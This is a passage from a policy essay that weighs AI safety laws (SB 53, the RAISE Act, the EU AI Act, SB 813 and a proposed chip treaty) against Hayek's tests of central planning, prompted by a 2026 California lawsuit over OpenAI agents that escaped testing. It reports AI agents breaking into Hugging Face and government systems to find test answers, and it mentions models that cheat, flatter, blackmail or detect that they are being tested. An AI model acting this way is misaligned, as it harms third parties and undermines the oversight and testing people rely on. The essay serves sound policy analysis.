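In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. He comes close to arguing that the risk was definite. His argument relies on what the company knew about particular models, so a judge need not estimate the chance of an apocalypse, although he also quotes current and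 former OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Bonta also makes the externality argument. He writes that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The press release for the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), opens with the same complaint.

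Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to Xinhua, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for a company of that size. A court might reach a much larger total by counting the people OpenAI misled, but the orders and the profits probably matter most.

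OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. This is a weak defence against a neighbour whose property OpenAI's agents entered. But if every laboratory has the problem, a general rule would be fairer than a lawsuit against one of them, and closer to Hayek's principles.

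The suit is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Some of his descriptions may be too strong. He lists attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If he means the Australian portal, he makes that breach sound worse than Albanese did.

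The gap between 80 incidents and 27 matters for any standard of proof. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him details of every incident it knows about. The companies that test models hold most of the evidence about how often models escape, so a state that demands strong evidence before it acts gives those companies a reason to withhold it. A duty to report escapes is therefore easier to justify than most other rules, because it requires little proof of danger and would produce the evidence that people on both sides want.

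### What the incidents are evidence of

The incidents are mainly evidence about accidents. Before 2026, someone could have called it speculative to suggest that a model under test might attack a stranger's computers. This has now happened more than once, at a company and at a government institute, so the risk of another such accident is definite in any ordinary sense.

They bear on misuse only indirectly. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a criminal could ask a similar system to carry out such an attack. Hugging Face concluded that such systems make long, patient attacks cheaper. That supports the fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Broughel thinks advocates of strict rules have their strongest case on biological weapons. He would accept legal limits on access to software that was likely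 to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

The incidents are weak evidence that AI could escape human control on a scale that threatens humanity. The agents were apparently trying to do well in a test, they killed nobody, and Hugging Face could repair the damage. The attack still alarmed a member of the METR investigation, whose article in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. This was a personal opinion, not a finding of the investigation.

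OpenAI lost control more than 80 times without a catastrophe, but that record is too short to show whether the risk is very small or intolerable. If each loss of control had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 80 of them safely. Later models will also be more capable than the ones that produced this record.

### Forecasts of extinction

Because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, people have asked experts to estimate it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, the figure that Soares's critic used for his invoice. The median among specialists in AI risk was 3%, and months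 of debate did little to narrow the gap.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. Since this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, the higher median suggests that many of these figures are rough impressions that depend on the wording.

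Both surveys came before the events of 2026, and neither group had any experience of predicting extinctions, so a calculation that multiplies their estimates by eight billion lives isn't very reliable. But a large share of the people who build these systems gave the danger at least one chance in ten, which makes it hard to dismiss as the fear of a few eccentrics.

### Can the case for doom be tested?

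The best-known argument for a much higher probability is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire strange goals, and that once these systems are much more capable than people, they will kill everyone in pursuing those goals.

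The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, object that no observation could count against this theory (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour proves little, because companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office has poisoned them. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They ask that the theory make some prediction about the weaker systems people can already study, and don't demand an actual murderous superintelligence as proof.

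They also reject the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, such as models that cheat, flatter or blackmail people, because they consider these failings human rather than alien. They don't accept the book's comparison of AI training to evolution either, which favoured survival but produced creatures with a taste for ice cream. Evolution can act on a brain only through the genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network, so they expect the results of training to be much closer to what the trainers wanted.

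In a point-by-point reply to the essay, the LessWrong commenter S.K. argued that no current model could survive without people or take over the world. A model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying, S.K. reasoned, so its good behaviour would be expected under either theory. S.K. added that human drives would be little comfort, given what some humans have done with power. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

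Good behaviour in today's models can be only weak evidence against the doom theory. Suppose someone gives the theory a 10% chance. If today's models would behave well 95% of the time under that theory and 99% of the time under its rival, seeing them behave well lowers the 10% only to about 9.6%. But the same reasoning limits what the pessimists can claim. If good behaviour in weak models is hardly evidence against their theory, they need to explain why bad behaviour in weak models is evidence for it. There is little reason to be confident in a theory that is compatible with both, and a state that restrained people because of such a theory would be relying on the argument alone.

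The attack on Hugging Face came eight months after the Mechanize essay, and it fits both sides' accounts. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks already have precedents in existing systems, including reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating. Breaking into a company to find test answers is reward hacking on a large scale. Pessimists can reply that they had long expected capable systems to pursue a goal by means nobody wanted. The attack is still evidence against the view that such behaviour would be harmless to outsiders.

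The disagreement that matters most for policy is over whether developers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think safety methods must work on the first try once a system is strong enough to kill everyone. The Mechanize founders expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can today, and in which developers find and correct problems. If the founders are right, ordinary rules and lawsuits have time to work.

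Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, takes a position between them. He thinks nobody knows how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do before such an AI exists. He finds parts of the book's main story implausible, because its fictional AI, Sable, receives no real safety testing and nobody suspects it of starting a plague. The summer's incidents give Kraus mixed support. Hugging Face quickly recognised its attacker as an AI system, but OpenAI, if Bonta is right, had missed the warning signs for weeks.

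### Extraordinary claims and tiny chances

Neil Chilson (2026) reviewed the same book for the libertarian magazine Reason in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He writes that the extraordinary claim that AI will kill everyone requires extraordinary evidence, but that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. He says they want governments to criminalise AI research, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, and destroy illegal data centres, from the air if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war.

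Chilson's demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable as a condition for those measures, but less so for a secure test site. His rule is about what to believe, and the state has to decide what to do while the question is open. A person can doubt that disaster is certain and still pay for protection against it, as people do when they insure a house without extraordinary evidence that it will burn down.

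Broughel worries about the opposite mistake, letting the size of a possible disaster make up for a lack of evidence. He warns against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment Yudkowsky named in 2007. An unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if the man refuses. The man thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but if he multiplies the tiny chance by a large enough number of deaths, he seems obliged to hand over the wallet. Broughel notes that cost-benefit analysis has the same problem with extinction, since a small chance of saving humanity can appear to justify almost any sacrifice.

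He therefore requires a minimum probability as well as a large harm. He thinks the state should treat a risk as existential only if someone has shown that widespread and irreversible harm is possible and "relatively likely under certain conditions". He accepts that bans or strict licences might then make sense. He does not say what probability counts as relatively likely.

Broughel also compares prevention with resilience, his term for relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. Of the eight scenarios he lists, he judges resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none, so he makes resilience the default. The count proves little, because in those four nobody can build human-level AI, it is harmless, or no policy could achieve the desired result. He leaves the choice open in every scenario where the danger is real and prevention could work, and those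 are the scenarios in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the mugging describes their argument. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they "aren't advocates of the precautionary principle" or of overregulation, and that they are not warning about a fringe risk to be on the safe side. They believe that AI will kill everyone with high probability if development continues as it is. If they are right, the danger easily passes Broughel's test, and the expected-harm standard would support very costly measures. But they give up the easier argument that a small chance is enough and must show that the chance is large, which their critics say they have not done.

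Kraus writes that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Whether this amounts to Pascal's mugging depends on how small the chance is. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss is about 31 million lives, and people wear seat belts on short drives to guard against much less likely events. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about eight lives, and the estimate would probably be too unreliable to act on.

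For existential risks, Broughel suggests a method that avoids putting a price on humanity. Officials would take the reduction in risk as given and look for the cheapest way to achieve it. If a secure test site removed as much danger as a ban, they would choose the site because it would be much cheaper. The method does not settle how much danger to remove, and someone who puts the risk at 0.38% will still disagree about that with someone who puts it at 10%.

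## Whether actual AI proposals are general rules or plans

Two people who put the risk at 0.38% and 10% can still agree on whether a law directs an industry, because the first six of Hayek's tests concern the form of a rule, not the size of the danger. The measures that critics call planning range from a duty to publish a safety document to international supervision of the world's AI chips. They differ in whom they cover and how much discretion they give officials.

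### California's SB 53

California's main law on catastrophic AI risk is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, and how it controls models it uses only internally. The law leaves the answers to the company, so one developer might treat a model as dangerous when it can help plan a cyberattack, and another only when it can carry one out alone.

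The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These duties apply in full to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving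 expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. "Foreseeable and material" is close to what Mill meant by a definite risk.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and must sue to do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The law gives no official the power to forbid a release, choose a company's tests or decide how many models it trains.

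SB 53 therefore does well on Hayek's tests. It fixes no price or quantity, companies can read it before they act, and they can defend themselves in court. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. When it does, it must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law will apply to it, which is the kind of certainty Hayek wanted.

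Oddly, the law makes each company obey rules it wrote itself. Suppose one developer promises to test hacking models only on computers with no internet connection, and another promises "appropriate security". If both run the same test on a connected computer, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. Both have the same legal duty, but the law penalises the more careful promise, so companies have a reason to promise little. A strict reader of Hayek's late work, such as Makovi, might also object that writing and publishing a document is a positive duty. But the duty applies only to companies that choose to build very large models, just as a ventilation rule applies only to people who choose to make matches.

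A bigger problem for the law's supporters is that it didn't cover the events of 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, considers this a mistake. The law's definitions help to explain why the attack wasn't covered. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. It also did far less than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its own developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

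*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench useless rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the state information to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank sympathetic to free markets, similarly calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law meant to gather evidence should have picked up an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and SB 53 needs a wider definition of an incident to do that.

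### Laws that cover only a few companies

Few companies have both the computing power and the revenue to meet SB 53's thresholds, and California legislators could have named most of them. This seems to conflict with Hayek's view that lawmakers should not know whom a rule will affect. But in *The Constitution of Liberty* he accepts that a general rule can apply only to a class of people, such as the blind or those above a certain age, if people inside and outside the class both recognise the distinction as justified.

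SB 53 arguably meets this condition. According to its preamble, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so they could hardly call the idea unreasonable. The class of companies it covers is also open, since a start-up that grows past both thresholds enters it and a company that falls below the revenue threshold leaves. By contrast, a law covering "companies that began in San Francisco in 2015 and sell a chatbot" would be worded as a general rule but would in effect be an order to OpenAI.

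The computing threshold is easier to defend than the revenue threshold. More computing power usually produces a more capable model, so it is related to danger. Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. A developer with $490 million in revenue could own the same model as one with $510 million without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Legislators chose the revenue threshold to spare smaller companies, and acknowledged that some of them might become dangerous later.

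The revenue threshold also weakens the argument that large companies want safety rules to keep out newcomers, because the cost falls on the incumbents. A follower of Hayek might still prefer one rule for all equally dangerous models, and Cochrane might reply that a start-up can't stay small forever if it wants to compete.

A fixed threshold can also become a worse measure of danger over time. Suppose the computing needed to build a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24, and the law would no longer cover it. In California, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to cover such models again. This is slow, but it means the officials who enforce the law cannot widen the range of models it covers.

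### New York's RAISE Act

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's frontier AI law in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hayek made much the same complaint about vague laws. Hochul signed a rewritten version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

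The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's duties and all its main thresholds, but is somewhat stricter. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and must describe its precautions "in detail". The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

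*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, finds that other parts of the Act depart markedly from California's law. The most striking clause forbids a large developer to build, release or run a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and paid its share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The clause creates a register rather than a licence, because the statement covers matters such as the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing in the Act lets the office reject a company because its models are dangerous or because the state already has enough AI companies. It therefore meets Hayek's condition that anyone who satisfies the published requirements may operate.

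New York gives officials more discretion than California does. The office can write regulations to implement the Act and may consider further reporting and publication duties if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It also divides its costs among the developers "in pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify the basis for those shares. Hayek would want the office to publish a formula. But he accepted agencies that make rules in advance and follow them, and the extra duties the Act mentions concern information, not how a company should build its models.

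The Act's exemptions fit less well with equality before the law. The Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and, by name, the Empire AI consortium, a state-supported research project. Yet a dangerous model puts outsiders at the same risk whether a company or a university trained it. Both states also exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definitions of catastrophic risk. This may be unavoidable, because states have limited power over the federal government, but the exclusion covers the institution that many classical liberals fear most.

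### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates a much wider range of AI than the two American states do, but its rules for general-purpose models are the closest equivalent to the states' laws. Companies have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, and "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

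The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread widely. A company can tell fairly well whether a model might help someone kill 50 people, but it is much harder to predict what an official will regard as a harmful effect on society. Hayek distrusted laws that leave so much to the person applying them. A voluntary code of practice makes the duties more predictable, because companies can use it to show that they comply.

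The Commission also has more discretion than any official in California. It can put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class, using criteria that include how many businesses use the model. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument. If it has serious concerns about a model, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

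These are large powers, but the EU does not use them to decide how many models Europe needs or what they should cost. A company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act's supporters can compare the power to withdraw a model with the power to recall a dangerous car, but car regulators usually have a clearer idea of what a defect is. A critic would do better to attack the breadth of "systemic risk" than to call the whole scheme central planning.

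### Private verification bodies

Stout objected that licensed verifiers would rebuild state oversight through a new set of intermediaries. California has since passed a law on such verifiers, and the law's history illustrates his concern.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill's drafts. An early one would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version included a state commission, and a California State Assembly analysis describes audits against an "advanced safety standard". The bill's source was Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, according to the Office of Senate Floor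 Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

Newsom signed a far weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates auditors that have shown they can assess AI risks, and it must set out procedures for suspending or removing them. No developer has to hire one. The law gives auditors no right to enter a company or demand its secrets, so they get only the access a client agrees to. If someone sues over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The final text drops the presumption in the developer's favour, which should please Stout and anyone who wants liability to keep its force.

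The law also includes safeguards against the conflicts of interest raised by the comparison with credit-rating agencies. A company may pay its auditor the market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the agency that designates auditors must consider conflicts of interest. These rules do not remove an auditor's incentive to please a client who might come back next year, or the client's freedom to choose its auditor. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. A company that hires one at random has a 20% chance of getting an undeserved clean report. If it can hire all three and rely on the most favourable report, the chance is about 49%. SB 813 does not forbid this, although the agency could discourage it.

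Supporters answer the broader charge by noting that the scheme is voluntary. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a flexible framework for finding out how best to evaluate AI. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made a Hayekian argument for the model when they proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good tests, so they should set the outcomes they want and let private regulators compete to achieve them. Stout himself acknowledges that verification pushed companies to deal with the underlying problems in simulations instead of merely protecting themselves. Ball also favours private bodies. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that he advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, a company that such bodies would inspect.

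Competition does not answer Stout's further objection that the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them, while verifiers examine whole systems and must re-examine them whenever they change. He also fears that a small set of licensed bodies would slow the spread of defensive AI, which people will need to detect and stop attacks. He prefers rules against specific misuse, which would let companies work out how to comply.

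A law forbidding anyone to use AI to break into a hospital's computers would pass all of Hayek's first six tests without restricting inventors. But Stout argues that auditors would struggle because legal categories such as "surveillance" no longer match what AI can do. A rule against misuse needs such categories too. Like Stout's identity checks, the rule would also do little about an attack by a model still in testing.

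His criticism may soon apply to California with much more force. On 18 September, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brings forward the deadline for the auditors' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. In the order, Newsom also asks officials whether the state should require large developers to keep auditors on site, have their safety documents independently verified, report more kinds of loss of control, and build a "kill switch" for frontier models. The recommendations were due on 16 November and were not yet public when Moses (2026) surveyed the state's laws at that time in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

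The proposal to verify safety documents would worry Hayek because auditors would use standards that an auditor had "determined to be adequate". If the state made verification compulsory on these terms, a private body would in effect write part of the law, and companies with different auditors could face different rules. The agency could prevent this by publishing a single standard, but that would remove the variety that made competing verifiers attractive.

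The kill switch could be a general rule, much like a law that every train must have brakes. Much depends on who may use it, which the order does not specify. If the developer controls the switch, the law has required a safety device, but if an official can use it, the law should state the conditions and give the company a quick hearing before a judge. The order left open whether the idea was feasible, but five days later the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) presented it as something the experts would advance.

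### Approval before release

Moses notes that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The federal review that began in 2026 is formally voluntary. Approval before release is therefore still mostly a proposal, and people use the phrase to mean two quite different things.

One approach resembles aircraft certification. The American regulator publishes safety standards and must certify any design that meets them. A similar AI law might list 500 tasks involved in making a biological weapon and forbid the release of any model that helps a novice complete more than a set number of them. A developer whose model passed would have a right to release it, and one whose model failed could ask a court to check whether the examiners had followed the published method. Hayek accepted permits for poisons and firearms on such terms.

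The other would let officials approve a model when they are satisfied that it is safe or in the public interest. They might consider its effect on employment, its answers to political questions or the number of similar models on the market. Two identical models could then get different decisions, and neither developer could have predicted which. This would give officials much of the power that Hayek feared. Cochrane imagines a scheme of this kind, in which officials question a chatbot about elections.

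The better version requires knowledge that may not exist. Examiners can test whether a model supplies a missing step in making a weapon, but no test shows that a model will never escape control, partly because the latest models often detect that they are being tested. A legislature that wants approval to cover this danger will be tempted to write "reasonably safe" and let officials decide what that means. Both the case for giving officials discretion and Hayek's case against it are strongest where the danger is least understood.

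Approval at release also comes too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. To cover such models, the state would have to approve training or testing, which would put its officials inside the laboratory while the company was still deciding what to build. California considered a middle course in 2024 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Moses describes it as requiring safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. These requirements set conditions on how a developer works without letting an official decide on each model.

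### Yudkowsky's argument from law

The most far-reaching proposal includes a theory of when force is acceptable. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all taxation ultimately rests on a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky grew up on libertarian science fiction and still agrees that government is force. But he thinks libertarians overlook a difference most people care about, which is that force in a well-run state is predictable and avoidable. People know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes, but they cannot learn the rules of every bandit.

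He does not claim that this makes a law just. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest can avoid punishment and still suffer a great wrong. But predictable force is less bad to live with, and Yudkowsky wants any force used against AI developers to be predictable. He wrote the post after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, partly to explain why such attacks are useless as well as wrong. If one executive disappeared, another would replace him, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips.

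His other principle is that laws should be made at a level that matches the reach of the harm. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it may hurt people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it may kill people on the other side of the planet, only an international agreement is enough. He puts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in this last group, because a country that banned it would be no safer if another country built it.

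This is a recognisably liberal way of dividing up authority, since it starts with consent and adds power only as outsiders come into danger. It explains why separate state laws could not protect the world from extinction, even though California, according to Newsom's order, is home to 32 of the 50 leading private AI companies. But how far a harm reaches cannot be the only consideration. An OpenAI agent in America broke into an Australian government website, but ordinary thieves also break into websites from distant countries, and nations usually deal with these crimes through their own courts and by helping one another's police. The case for a treaty depends on harm that is both worldwide and too large to put right afterwards.

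The principle also determines who should make a law, but not what kind of law it should be. Predictability doesn't determine the kind of law either. A government could announce ten years ahead that each shoe factory must make 40,000 pairs a year and that owners who fall short will go to prison. Every owner could predict the punishment and avoid it, but the law would still be central planning. Yudkowsky's standard matches Hayek's demand that people know the rules in advance, but omits his demand that the rules leave production to the producers.

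One reader of the post objected that Yudkowsky had not shown that states are the source of predictable force. The reader pointed out that Parliament fought the king in the English Civil War partly because he was breaking established rules, and that modern states that make exceptions for their executives also use force capriciously. The sudden blacklisting of Anthropic would be a recent example. The criticism means that the treaty would have to restrain the governments enforcing it as well as the companies. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was describing an ideal that he admits not every country meets.

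### Chips under supervision

Yudkowsky wants a law against making general AI any more capable. He would set the limit cautiously because nobody knows where the danger begins. To enforce it, governments would gather the expensive specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres, where people could use them only under international supervision. If a country built a secret datacentre and diplomacy failed, other countries would destroy it with conventional weapons.

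The ban itself is a general prohibition that sets no price and does not require anyone to produce anything. Yudkowsky writes that Altman, "like everyone else on Earth", would be told not to build a superintelligence. If he is right that a superintelligence would kill everyone, the ban forbids harm as plainly as any law could, and it resembles a ban on phosphorus matches more than a five-year plan. If he is wrong, the ban is a very damaging mistake, but it would still pass Hayek's first six tests and fail the seventh.

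The supervised datacentres are harder to classify, because the same chips have many harmless uses. A hospital might want them to read scans, and a film studio to create visual effects. If a supervisor checked only whether each job would break the limit on capabilities, both would still buy computing time from whoever owned the chips, at an agreed price and without having to justify their purposes. The supervisor would be directing traffic in Hayek's sense. International inspectors already keep track of nuclear fuel in roughly this way, while power companies buy it commercially. Yudkowsky makes a related comparison, saying that the world slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone obey the nuclear inspectorate every day.

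Suppose the treaty's cap on chips leaves too little computing time for everyone. The price rises, and the hospital complains that a studio has outbid it. The supervisors could leave the price alone, or they could start reserving time for medicine, then for research, then for whichever governments had signed the treaty. If they reserved time, they would be deciding what an important part of the economy was for. Yudkowsky's post does not say how people would share the chips, and this omission matters more to the charge of planning than his much-criticised remarks about air strikes.

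Even supervisors who never ration anything would need wide discretion. If developers keep learning to do more with less computing, a fixed limit will gradually permit more dangerous systems, as it would under SB 53. Waiting for every signatory's parliament to approve a lower limit each time would take too long, so the supervisors would need the power to lower it quickly. They would also have to judge which research might lead to a breakthrough. There would be no independent court above the great powers unless the treaty created one, and a country that denied having a secret datacentre would need somewhere to make its case before facing a missile strike.

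*Rules before Governance (AI edition)*, by amphobian, makes a different objection. Amphobian agrees that AI needs legal limits but wants them to define a right to work on AI safely, with little administrative power. People learn to control clever machines by tinkering with stupider ones, amphobian argues, so confining the work to governments and approved companies would put powerful AI in the worst hands and produce less knowledge of how to make it safe. This objection only partly applies to Yudkowsky's plan, because he would stop governments too. But any government strong enough to take over a supervised datacentre would still have an obvious reason to do so.

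Yudkowsky would say that ordinary people lose little, since hardly anyone wants to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips. That is true of the ban, but gathering the chips affects everyone who uses AI, and critics can fairly call it control over an industry's main input. Hayek's exception for emergencies could still allow it for a time if the danger were as great as Yudkowsky believes.

### Where the charge of planning fits

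The table applies Hayek's first six tests. It leaves out the seventh, the comparison of costs and benefits, because its result depends on how likely a disaster is.

| Measure | Leaves prices and quantities alone | Known beforehand | Same for everyone | Little official discretion | Court review | Permit by right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes, within an open class | Yes | Yes | No permit needed |
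| RAISE Act | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, with exemptions | Partly | Yes | Yes, on filing a statement |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes | No permit needed |
| Voluntary auditors (SB 813) | Yes | Criteria due in 2027 | Yes | Partly | Not spelled out | Not guaranteed to auditors |
| Compulsory auditors who set the standard | Yes | No | No | No | Not yet specified | Depends on the auditor |
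| Approval against published tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval at officials' discretion | Not necessarily | No | No | No | Weak | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes, if the line is clear | Yes | Depends on the line | Needs a tribunal | No permit available |
| Supervised chips | Only without rationing | Partly | Depends on the treaty | No | Needs a tribunal | Depends on the treaty |

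SB 53, the RAISE Act and the version of SB 813 that became law are not central planning, because none of them dictates what a company makes. Critics can still call them useless or the first step towards something worse. The EU's rules are open to Hayek's separate and serious complaint about official discretion. The charge of planning fits discretionary approval if officials may consider how many models the market needs, and it fits a chip treaty whose supervisors ration computing time. Compulsory auditors who write their own standards would be closer to unaccountable lawmakers than to planners.

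California went from requiring a document to considering resident auditors and a kill switch in less than a year, which gives some support to the critics' prediction that small powers grow. But Newsom's order cites, among other reasons, AI agents that had hacked other companies and people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons. California may be grabbing power or responding to new evidence of danger, and the order alone does not show which.

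SB 53 satisfies nearly all of these tests, but it did not apply to the most alarming AI incident so far. The chip treaty would do the most to prevent a superintelligence, but it fits the tests least well. Rules against known dangers can be short and certain because people can describe what they are forbidding. A classical liberal who mainly fears cyberattacks and biological weapons can therefore support effective rules without giving up much of Hayek's position. One who fears extinction from a system that nobody yet knows how to test has to accept either more discretion than Hayek liked or a ban broad enough to make discretion unnecessary.

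## Whether slowing AI also harms outsiders

A ban on advanced AI would stop any good the technology might do as well as the danger. If AI could lead to a cure for a cancer in five years and a law delays the cure for another five, people who could have lived will die. Many of them will be outsiders too, in the sense that they had no part in building, selling or using AI and nobody asked them whether they accept the delay.

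Andreessen makes the harshest version of the charge that slowing AI harms outsiders. He says AI could fix many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls the deaths such an AI would have prevented "a form of murder" if someone stops it from existing. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. On that estimate, a developer that earned $10 billion from a medical model would create $490 billion of value for others. Much of that would go to paying customers, but some would reach people who never dealt with the company, such as those who escape an infection because others have been cured. A state that counted AI's external costs but not these external benefits would slow it too much.

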